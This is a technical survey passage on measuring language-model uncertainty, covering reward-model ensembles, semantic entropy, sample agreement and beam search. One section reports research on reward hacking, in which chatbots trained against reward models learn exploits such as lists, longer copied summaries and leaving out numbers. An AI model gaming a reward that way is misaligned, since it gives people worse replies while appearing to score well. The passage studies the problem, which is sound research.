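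A single human choice between two summaries does not measure uncertainty, so Gleave and Irving used an artificial labeller, which they call an oracle. The oracle was a reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons. They treated its probabilities as the truth, which gave them an uncertainty label for every pair of summaries. They then drew labels at random from those probabilities and trained the ensembles on them. They measured an ensemble's error on a pair by the KL divergence between the oracle's prediction and the ensemble's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

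The Spearman correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and reached 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, if the ranks were related as they are in a joint normal distribution, the one with more variance of two randomly chosen pairs of summaries would also have more error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Giving the members different samples of the data raised the average correlation slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

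Gleave and Irving also tested the variance in active learning, where a model is used to choose which examples people should label next. They allowed up to 4,096 human labels for the reward model. To choose each example, they drew 16 random comparisons and picked the one on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. This should have beaten random selection if variance showed what the model had yet to learn, but it didn't, and neither did two other selection rules they tried. The averaged predictions were still well calibrated. So an ensemble can give good probabilities even when the disagreement among its members is a poor guide to where those probabilities are off.

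Gleave and Irving's explanation is that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained base. Ensembles had worked for active learning in simulated robotics and Atari games, where researchers trained the networks from scratch. Fine-tuning a language model needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members similar. Gleave and Irving suggest training several smaller base models instead of one large one. Extrapolating from their results, they also think thousands of fine-tuned members might be enough.

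Eisenstein and colleagues later trained several base models, which the earlier study had not done. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, these reward models performed almost identically. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

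The differences appeared once Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models to choose among replies. Given 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues also had one reward model pick a winner and the others score it. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first scored the winner much higher than those from other runs did, which suggests that models sharing a pretraining run were overrating the same replies. This held at all three sizes. The result supports Gleave and Irving's explanation fairly directly, because the fine-tuning was the same in both cases and only the pretraining seed differed.

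### Which design works best?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares a head ensemble, a LoRA ensemble, test-time dropout and a single-head method, using much newer models. It starts from Qwen 3, a family of general language models, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen 3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The Qwen 3 models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the Skywork models have up to 8 billion. The paper trains each method on one of three preference datasets, then uses it to predict the preferences in RewardBench, a standard test set.

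No method is best in every setting. Methods that leave the network frozen, including the head ensemble, do much better when the network has already been tuned for reward modelling. On the general Qwen 3 models, they do worse than the LoRA ensemble and test-time dropout, for which *RewardUQ* fine-tunes the network. A possible explanation is that a general model's embedding contains only part of what determines people's preferences, and only fine-tuning can change the embedding. According to *RewardUQ*, most earlier work started from general models and could have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling.

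These rankings don't show directly how well variance predicts error. *RewardUQ* ranks methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. With accuracy a, let CT be the share of all predictions that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The score is

CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident in 60 of those 80 and in 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.60/0.84 − 0.10/0.36 = 0.44. With no uncertainty estimate, every prediction would count as confident and it would score 0.40. A reward model that is always confident but 90% accurate would score 0.62. Some of the tuned networks' advantage therefore comes from their higher accuracy. *RewardUQ* reports that they also have a better balance between confident correct predictions and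 confident errors.

The scores improve less and less as models get larger. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence: larger models make more confident predictions, and confident errors don't fall fast enough to compensate. The calibration results are mixed. Two Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, had similarly well-calibrated predicted probabilities, though the smaller one was slightly overconfident in the few cases where it was sure. The clearest failure was at 32 billion parameters, where the head ensemble's confidence bounds became much less reliable.

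The single-head method scored highest in most settings, though the head ensemble beat it for models trained on one of the three collections. Its uncertainty doesn't come from disagreement. The head computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and the uncertainty for a reply with embedding z is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H adds up, over all the training pairs, how the embeddings of the two replies differed, plus a small constant. In effect, u is low for replies that vary in ways the training pairs covered well and high for replies that vary in ways they didn't. Take an embedding of just two numbers. If the squared differences between replies in the training pairs add up to 99 for the first number and 0 for the second, and the constant is 1, then u is 1/√100 = 0.1 for the embedding (1, 0) and 1 for the embedding (0, 1). An ensemble could miss the second case if all its heads happened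 to extrapolate the same way. But like the heads, this method depends on the embedding, and it can't flag a reply as unusual if the embedding makes it look ordinary.

### Disagreement in larger networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found a reason why disagreement might shrink as networks grow, even if they are no better informed. The argument starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose there are two such members, and each contains one model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another that gives it 0.1. Both members average 0.5, so the disagreement between them is zero, although the models inside each one disagree sharply.

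If models vary independently with variance s², the averages of groups of M models have variance s²/M, so groups of 64 have 1/64 of the original variance. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The total disagreement among all the models is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them. Larger groups shift more of it within the groups, where comparing group averages doesn't measure it.

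Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photos of animals and vehicles. Treated as 24 separate members, the networks disagreed more on photos of house numbers, as they should, because they had never seen any in training. When Kirsch sorted the same networks into fewer, larger groups and compared the group averages, the disagreement shrank and became a slightly worse way to tell house numbers from familiar images.

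Kirsch also suggests that a single wide network may act like an ensemble internally, because it averages over many units. Most of the uncertainty would then be hidden inside each network, where comparing two networks would not reveal it. Consistent with this, when Kirsch widened small networks trained on handwritten digits, ten copies disagreed less on both digits and unfamiliar images, while accuracy hardly changed. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network, and they disagreed about as much as ten separately trained networks. Kirsch says that other explanations could account for these results. One is a theoretical result that, under certain training conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their starting weights.

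Disagreement can shrink without becoming a worse warning. As the digit networks grew wider, they disagreed less but became slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. A variance threshold chosen for a small model could still be far too high for a large one and flag almost nothing.

Kirsch tested image models, and even the largest was far smaller than today's language models. The growing overconfidence in *RewardUQ* would be expected if the collapse also occurs in language models, but it could have other causes, such as overfitting. In the T5 experiments, separately pretrained reward models continued to disagree as their size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. These studies give reason to watch for the collapse in large language models, but they do not directly demonstrate it there.

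### Training a chatbot against an ensemble

Reward hacking, also called overoptimisation, is what happens when a chatbot learns to get high scores from a reward model without giving better replies. An ensemble might prevent this if its members make different mistakes, since a reply that fools one member would get low scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the members' scores into one reward. They used the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here is how each rule would treat three replies, with a multiple of 0.5:

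| Reply | Five members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Bad reply that fools one member | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad reply that fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the reply that one member overrates above the good reply, but the other two rules do not. All three rules give the top rank to the reply that every member overrates.

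Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from one Pythia model, a small open language model, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A much larger reward model replaced human judges, both to label the training comparisons and to score the results. The chatbot was another Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, it generated up to 12,500 replies to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the best. The ensembles' picks were up to about 30% better than a single reward model's. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, the advantage grew to about 75%. Reward hacking did not occur with the two cautious rules in these experiments, but it did occur with the mean when the labels were flipped.

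Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot's weights to raise its reward. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. With the flipped labels, variance among the reward models grew about 2.5 times over training when the reward was their mean score, but only by about 20% when the reward included a penalty on variance. The chatbot had evidently been moving towards replies on which the reward models disagreed, and the variance penalty mostly stopped this.

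Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with comparisons made by people. They compared ensembles of five reward models from one pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs. On Reddit summaries, they let each reward model or ensemble pick the best of up to 64 candidates, then had a larger reward model compare the choice with an ordinary summary from the same system. These are the results for their largest reward models:

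| Who picks the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Both ensembles in the table use the plain mean, which usually did about as well as the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Much of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, and the variance added little. The larger reward model may also have scored responses too generously, because it was trained on the same human comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general Google language model from 2023, to judge chatbots trained by reinforcement learning, they found more reward hacking.

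They then looked for tricks the trained systems had learned. In the human comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble from different pretraining runs, about half of the assistant's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances for error. Training against individual members produced the same kinds of change. The ensemble members all scored these replies highly, so the variance between their scores did not reveal the problem.

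Such errors persist because all the members learn from the same comparisons, which can contain a slight preference that is harmless within the range they cover. In the Reddit data, people liked somewhat longer summaries. Every member can learn from this that longer is better, and the data don't show where that stops being true. Reinforcement learning then pushes the summaries far beyond the lengths people compared, and all the members extrapolate in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected replies but underestimate it far from the training data. They suspect test-time dropout has the same weakness.

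This also helps explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. Randomly flipping labels affects each ensemble member somewhat differently, which produces the kind of error an ensemble can detect. And since the larger reward model served as the ground truth, any exploit that also raised its score would have counted as an improvement.

Designs that need less compute can also help. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear heads on one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, and training a chatbot against them led to less overoptimisation than training against a single head. But sharing a network limits how much the heads can differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective than linear heads against reward hacking. This fits the finding in *RewardUQ* that the LoRA ensemble does better on general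 models.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and had them score a correct answer about who created Superman. The ten scores varied widely. Their method therefore penalizes the chatbot more for moving towards replies whose scores vary more. In a simulated choice among three options, the system ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time when training ignored variance and 0.15% of the time when it accounted for variance. They also trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, 80 times with each approach, using ten reward models built on Google's Gemma. Results varied less from run to run with the variance-aware method.

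Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their method is no more likely than the standard one to leave the chatbot worse than it started. One assumption is that each reward score equals the true reward plus random noise that averages to zero. If every reward model overrates long summaries, the errors don't average to zero, and the proof doesn't apply. Variance on long summaries would be low, so the method would let the chatbot move towards them freely.

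Eisenstein and colleagues found the tricks by checking how features such as length and the number of lists differed between the trained systems' output and the original comparison data. The jump in list use from 8% to about 50% was obvious even though the ensemble's members agreed. Counting lists needs no correctness labels, but someone has to think of doing it first.

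## How is uncertainty computed from repeated samples?

Repeated sampling needs only one trained model and the text it writes, but the user has to decide which answers match. This is easy when the answers are single numbers or multiple-choice letters. Matching free-text answers usually requires a second model, and the score then depends on how accurately that model judges which answers match.

### Counting matching answers

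Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) to get better answers, not to measure uncertainty. They sampled 40 step-by-step replies to each question from a model and took a vote on the final answers alone, so replies that reach the answer 18 by different reasoning still agree. With PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, the vote raised accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

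Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the reply, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%. This was almost the same as a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its sampled replies. Plain counts also have the advantage of needing only the text.

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three scores based on these counts. Let p₁ be the share of samples that give the most common answer, p₂ the share that give the second most common, and so on. Then:

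agreement = p₁

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

gap = p₁ − p₂

Suppose ten samples split 7, 2, 1 among three answers. Agreement is 0.7 and the gap is 0.5. Entropy is 0.80 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). High agreement or a large gap indicates confidence, whereas high entropy indicates uncertainty. Here are the same scores for two other splits:

| Split of ten samples | Agreement | Entropy | Gap |
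|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.4 |

The scores rank these questions differently. The even split between two answers is the least uncertain of the three by entropy, because there are only two candidates, but the most uncertain by the gap, because neither candidate is ahead. Its agreement score is the same as that of the question in the bottom row.

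Lyu and colleagues divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, so that it runs from 0 to 1, then subtract the result from 1 so that high values mean confidence. The 7, 2, 1 split scores 0.27, and any even split scores 0, whether between two answers or ten.

Lyu and colleagues tested the three scores on nine sets of reasoning questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 gets 0.25. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, the three scores were close, with the gap at 0.114, entropy at 0.116 and agreement at 0.119, and all three beat the confidence that the model stated in words, at 0.154. For Codex, an older OpenAI model, agreement was best at 0.151 and entropy worst at 0.175. Lyu and colleagues recommend the gap as a default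 because it was usually best or close to it.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Replies to an open question can agree without matching word for word. Suppose that, of the seven replies that agree about the road from Sweden to Finland, four read "The road ran through Tornio" and three read "It went by way of Tornio". If we count each wording as a separate answer, the split becomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28 nats, although the model's uncertainty about the route has not changed.

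Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to remove this effect. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Take the answers one at a time, and ask an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to compare each with the first answer in every existing group. It checks both directions.
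3. If each answer implies the other, put the new answer in that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group or, if the probabilities aren't available, take the group's share of the samples.
5. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The two wordings of the Tornio answer now fall into one group, so the split is 7, 2, 1 again and the entropy is back to 0.80.

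The entailment model needs the question as well as the answers. "Paris" implies nothing on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it implies that the capital of France is Paris. Requiring entailment in both directions puts vague and specific answers in separate groups, which isn't always what a user wants. For example, Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes gave only the year. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the procedure separated the two and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

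Comparing each answer only with the first member of a group saves work, but it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. An entailment model's judgements may not follow this rule. Suppose the model labels A and B as matching, and B and C as matching, but not A and C. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a new group, so the entropy of the three answers is 0.64. If B comes first, all three end up in one group and the entropy is 0.

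If step 4 uses probabilities, an answer's length affects the result, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities and so shrinks with length. Two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.25, but ten give about 0.001. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives both answers 0.5, and rescale the group totals to add up to 1. They acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. Discrete semantic entropy, which uses counts instead, avoids the problem and did about as well in their tests. Both versions predicted errors better than entropy without grouping.

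### Measuring similarity without groups

Some answers are similar but not the same. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to which city had Zeus as its patron god. Its method scores the similarity of every pair of answers from 0 to 1 instead of sorting them into groups.

One way to measure the similarity of two answers is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in both. This is quick, but it gives "The road ran through Tornio" and "The road never ran through Tornio" a similarity of 0.83, because they share five of six words, even though they contradict each other. An alternative from Lin and colleagues uses the probability that an entailment model assigns to one answer implying the other, averaged over both directions.

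The simplest score from these similarities is the average pairwise dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. For the 7, 2, 1 split, with similarity 1 inside a group and 0 between groups, 49 + 4 + 1 = 54 of the 10 × 10 similarities are 1, so the score is 0.46. This is the chance that two answers picked at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, will differ.

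The Laplacian eigenvalue score estimates how many different meanings the answers contain. It treats the answers as points in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links. Let W be the table of similarities and D a diagonal matrix of its row sums. The normalised Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of L, the score is the sum of max(0, 1 − λₖ).

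This works as a count because, by a standard theorem, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces in the network. In the 7, 2, 1 example, the groups have no links between them, so three eigenvalues are 0. The other seven are 1 and add nothing, so the score is 3.

When answers are partly similar, the score can fall between whole numbers. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2s/(1 + s), and the score is 2/(1 + s). Identical answers count as one meaning and unrelated answers as two. If "Olympia" and "Greece" have a similarity of 0.5, they count as 1.33 meanings.

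The eigenvalue score does not always reflect how often each meaning occurs. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, ten answers split 7, 2, 1 among three meanings and ten answers split 4, 3, 3 both score 3, although their average dissimilarities are 0.46 and 0.66.

Researchers have derived several other scores from the same table. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, a 2026 comparison, describes two of them. Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of L to place the answers in a space where distance reflects difference in meaning. Kernel language entropy calculates an entropy from the eigenvalues of a smoothed version of the network, and it is high when the answers form many separate clusters. Most of the extra work is in comparing the answers, because 20 samples make 190 pairs and each pair must be checked in both directions. *Improved Confidence Estimates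 for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that anyone who computes one of these scores might as well compute the others, and merges them into one.

Replacing one score with another can change most of the answers a user sends for checking. Chen and colleagues took the 10% of questions in a science test that each method rated most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 Alibaba model. The lists from semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score shared only about 24% of their questions, compared with 10% expected by chance. With the top 30%, the overlap was 42%, compared with 30% by chance.

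### Scoring the answer the user sees

Entropy and average dissimilarity describe the whole set of answers to a question, but a user usually sees only one answer. Lin and colleagues call a score for the whole set "uncertainty" and a score for a single answer "confidence". They found that confidence better predicted whether that answer was correct.

In the 7, 2, 1 example, an answer's average dissimilarity to the ten samples depends on which group it belongs to:

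| Answer shown | Dissimilarity to the samples | Entropy of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| One of the seven | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| One of the two | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The odd one out | 0.9 | 0.80 |

Entropy gives the same warning in every row. It can't show that the user has received an answer the model rarely gives.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine this dissimilarity with the probability the model gave to the answer shown:

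CoCoA score = uncertainty from the answer's own probability × average dissimilarity to the samples

The first factor can be the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. If an answer from the group of seven has probability 0.5, its score is 0.69 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the odd one out has probability 0.05, its score is 3.00 × 0.9 = 2.70. When every sample matches the answer exactly, the second factor and the score are both 0, however improbable the answer is. Vashurin and colleagues call the multiplication a heuristic, but it did better than adding the two factors.

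Semantic entropy also combines probabilities with meaning, but it sums the probabilities of many answers, while CoCoA uses the probability of only the answer shown. Vashurin and colleagues argue that summing adds noise, because a model can give very different probabilities to two answers that mean the same thing.

They tested the methods with a prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much answer quality improves as a system refuses its most uncertain answers. Random refusals score 0 and perfectly ordered ones score 1. These are the results on question answering for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, when the answer shown was the most probable of the samples:

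| Score | PRR |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.397 |
| Average pairwise dissimilarity | 0.422 |
| Per-token probability of the answer shown | 0.532 |
| CoCoA, using that per-token probability | 0.571 |

The answer's own probability, which requires no extra samples, did much better than either score for the whole set. Comparing the answer with the samples added a smaller improvement. On summaries of news articles, CoCoA was slightly worse than per-token probability alone, at 0.450 against 0.458. CoCoA also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used when a provider returns only text.

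### Choosing the settings

The number of samples to draw depends mainly on how much compute is available. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, the agreement measured from ten samples will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for forty samples. Lyu and colleagues found that confidence scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, improved sharply over the first 3 to 5 samples and usually levelled off after 15 to 20. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.

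Temperature controls how random the samples are. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a question has three one-token answers, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1:

| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
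| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

With many samples, agreement would be 0.91 at the lowest temperature and 0.52 at the highest, even though the model is the same. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature, and a threshold chosen at one temperature won't carry over to another. Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.5 or 0.7 in their 2022 self-consistency work, Lyu and colleagues at 0.4, and Farquhar and colleagues at 1. Many systems also exclude improbable tokens, which removes rare answers from the samples.

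Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. However, Chen and colleagues list the number of samples, the temperature, the prompt wording and the threshold for a match among the choices that change uncertainty estimates. Both can be right, since a change that raises every score may have little effect on how the questions rank by uncertainty.

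Temperature can also change how answers rank by uncertainty. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) took answers to trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, and scored them by their dissimilarity to ten samples. The PRR was 0.703 at temperature 0.7, 0.742 at 1 and 0.680 at 1.7. The researchers had reweighted the samples to undo the effect of temperature on how often each answer appeared, so the differences would not come simply from a change of scale.

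The choice of test for matching answers had a similar effect. When Fadeeva and colleagues measured similarity with a model trained to rate how alike two sentences are, instead of an entailment model, Gemma's average PRR over six sets of questions fell from 0.630 to 0.567. The entailment model may have done better because two sentences can be very alike and still give different answers, as when they differ only in a date.

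A user also has to decide how strict the test should be, which depends on the question. "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same answer for someone writing a timeline by year, but may not be for someone checking a contract. If two samples give the full date and one gives only the year, the entropy is 0 under the looser test and 0.64 under the stricter one.

### Correcting for answers the samples miss

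A small sample tends to make a model look more certain than it is. If a model gives 20 answers with equal probability, the true entropy is ln 20 = 3.00 nats. Ten samples can contain at most ten of those answers, so the entropy calculated from them can't exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats. If a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, all ten samples will be the first answer about 35% of the time, and the calculated entropy will then be 0 instead of the true 0.33 nats.

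Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate insect diversity from a small catch. A classic remedy, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of answers that appear exactly once by the sample size to estimate the total probability of all the answers not yet seen. In the 7, 2, 1 split, one answer appears once, so the estimate is 1/10, or 10%. When all ten answers differ, the estimate is 100%, which leaves no probability for the answers that did appear, and the usual entropy correction based on it fails.

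*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the unseen probability differently. For a trial value m, it divides the remaining 1 − m among the answers in the sample in proportion to their counts, and divides m equally among the unseen answers. A separate method estimates how many unseen answers there are. An answer with probability p is absent from n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected total probability that n samples miss is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all the answers. SENECA chooses the m that equals this sum. McCabe and Huang therefore call the estimate "self-consistent", a term that here does not refer to voting among answers.

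For the 7, 2, 1 split, m is about 0.095 if we assume one unseen answer. This lowers the probabilities of the three observed answers to about 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. SENECA then divides each answer's contribution to the entropy by the chance that the answer would appear at least once in ten samples. That chance is almost 1 for the first answer but only 0.61 for the third, so the division increases the third answer's contribution more, to compensate for rare answers that the sample missed. The entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00 nats.

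McCabe and Huang tested the method on simulated samples of ten. When there were 20 to 50 equally likely answers, the typical error in the entropy fell from 1.39 nats to 0.49. With 2 to 10 answers, it fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

The benefit was much smaller on real language models. McCabe and Huang tested five models, with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. SENECA had a slightly higher average AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy, but so did several older corrections, all within 0.001 of one another. More accurate entropy estimates don't necessarily change the ranking of the questions much. Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue score, which doesn't estimate entropy, had the highest average AUROC.

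*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) presents an earlier correction, which estimates the total number of meanings a model might produce and adjusts semantic entropy for the ones the sample missed. It too gave more accurate entropies and was better at identifying wrong answers.

When all the samples agree, SENECA sets m to 0 and makes no correction, so the entropy stays at 0. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it would therefore make no correction in the 35% of cases where the second answer never appears.

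### Replacing random samples with beam search

Random sampling also wastes computation on duplicates. Fadeeva and colleagues found that when Gemma's answers were two to four tokens long, about 30–50% of its samples duplicated earlier ones. In one example, ten samples included "cancer" four times and "breast cancer" three times, but never "tuberculosis", the model's second most probable answer, with a probability of 0.15. An answer with that probability will be missing from ten random samples about 20% of the time.

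One method replaces random sampling with beam search, which builds several answers in parallel and keeps only the most probable partial answers at each step. This produces a list of distinct answers with their probabilities. In the same example, beam search found ten different answers, including "tuberculosis", whose probabilities added up to about 63%.

Beam search lists each answer only once, so counting answers would give a rare one as much weight as a common one. Fadeeva and colleagues instead weight each answer by its share of the list's total probability. Suppose beam search finds three unrelated answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, so the dissimilarity score for the first answer is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. The true value could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on whether the answers that the search didn't find, which hold the other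 20% of the probability, agree with the first one.

Beam search therefore replaces the random error of sampling with a fixed error from the answers it leaves out. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that M answers from beam search give a smaller expected squared error than M random samples whenever those answers cover more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the model's probability. For ten answers, the threshold is 84.2%, which only 22.7% of the trivia questions they checked with Gemma reached. The threshold assumes the worst case, so beam search can still have a smaller error below it if the answers it leaves out are about as similar to the one shown as the answers it includes.

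That seems to have happened in their experiments. Here are the PRRs for the dissimilarity score with ten answers per question, averaged over six sets of questions. The "instruct" models have had further training to follow instructions:

| Model | Random sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
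| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.327 | 0.355 |

The gains are small, and for some models they are within the margin of error, but all six are in the same direction. Semantic entropy improved more, from 0.401 to 0.472 for the base version of Gemma, though it remained well behind the dissimilarity score. Beam search also needed fewer answers. On trivia questions, its results levelled off at about five answers, while random sampling improved more slowly and did worse at every number of answers tested above one.

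The advantage disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens, because random samples of that length rarely repeat word for word. Like CoCoA, the method needs the model's token probabilities. Users who see only text, or who need longer answers, still have to use random samples.

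## How well does agreement predict correctness on factual and reasoning questions?

In almost every published test, a model's answer is more likely to be right when its samples agree, but the strength of this relationship varies widely. In the study that made semantic entropy well known, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones about 79% of the time. But on hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) usually gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and almost half of those answers were wrong.

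### Short factual answers

Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* study of semantic entropy covered six open models from 2023: three sizes of LLaMA 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral. It used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple maths word problems. The models answered each question in one sentence. The researchers judged the correctness of one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and computed the semantic entropy from ten separate samples.

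| Score | Average AUROC | Use of correctness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | None |
| P(True) | 0.698 | Up to 20 examples in the prompt |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 | None |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.687 | Training set |

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. Semantic entropy beat both methods that used labels, P(True) and a trained classifier, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The classifier did worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive on stronger models.

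They aim to use semantic entropy to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. They exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception or reasons badly in a systematic way. But their labels counted all wrong answers, including these, so they regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

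The result also suggests that a large share of these models' mistakes were arbitrary errors, probably partly because of the choice of test. Some of the questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes with them. The models then had to recall facts they may never have learned well, and answers that rely on such facts can be expected to vary from sample to sample.

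Agreement predicts correctness much less well on questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that people often get wrong, using five samples per question. Average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Both are close to zero, so the samples mostly agreed even when the answer was wrong.

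### Testing the consistency hypothesis

Agreement is informative only if right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) defined and tested three versions of this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. The table applies all three versions to two invented sets of ten answers. Each cell gives the average similarity for right answers, then for wrong ones, where identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0.

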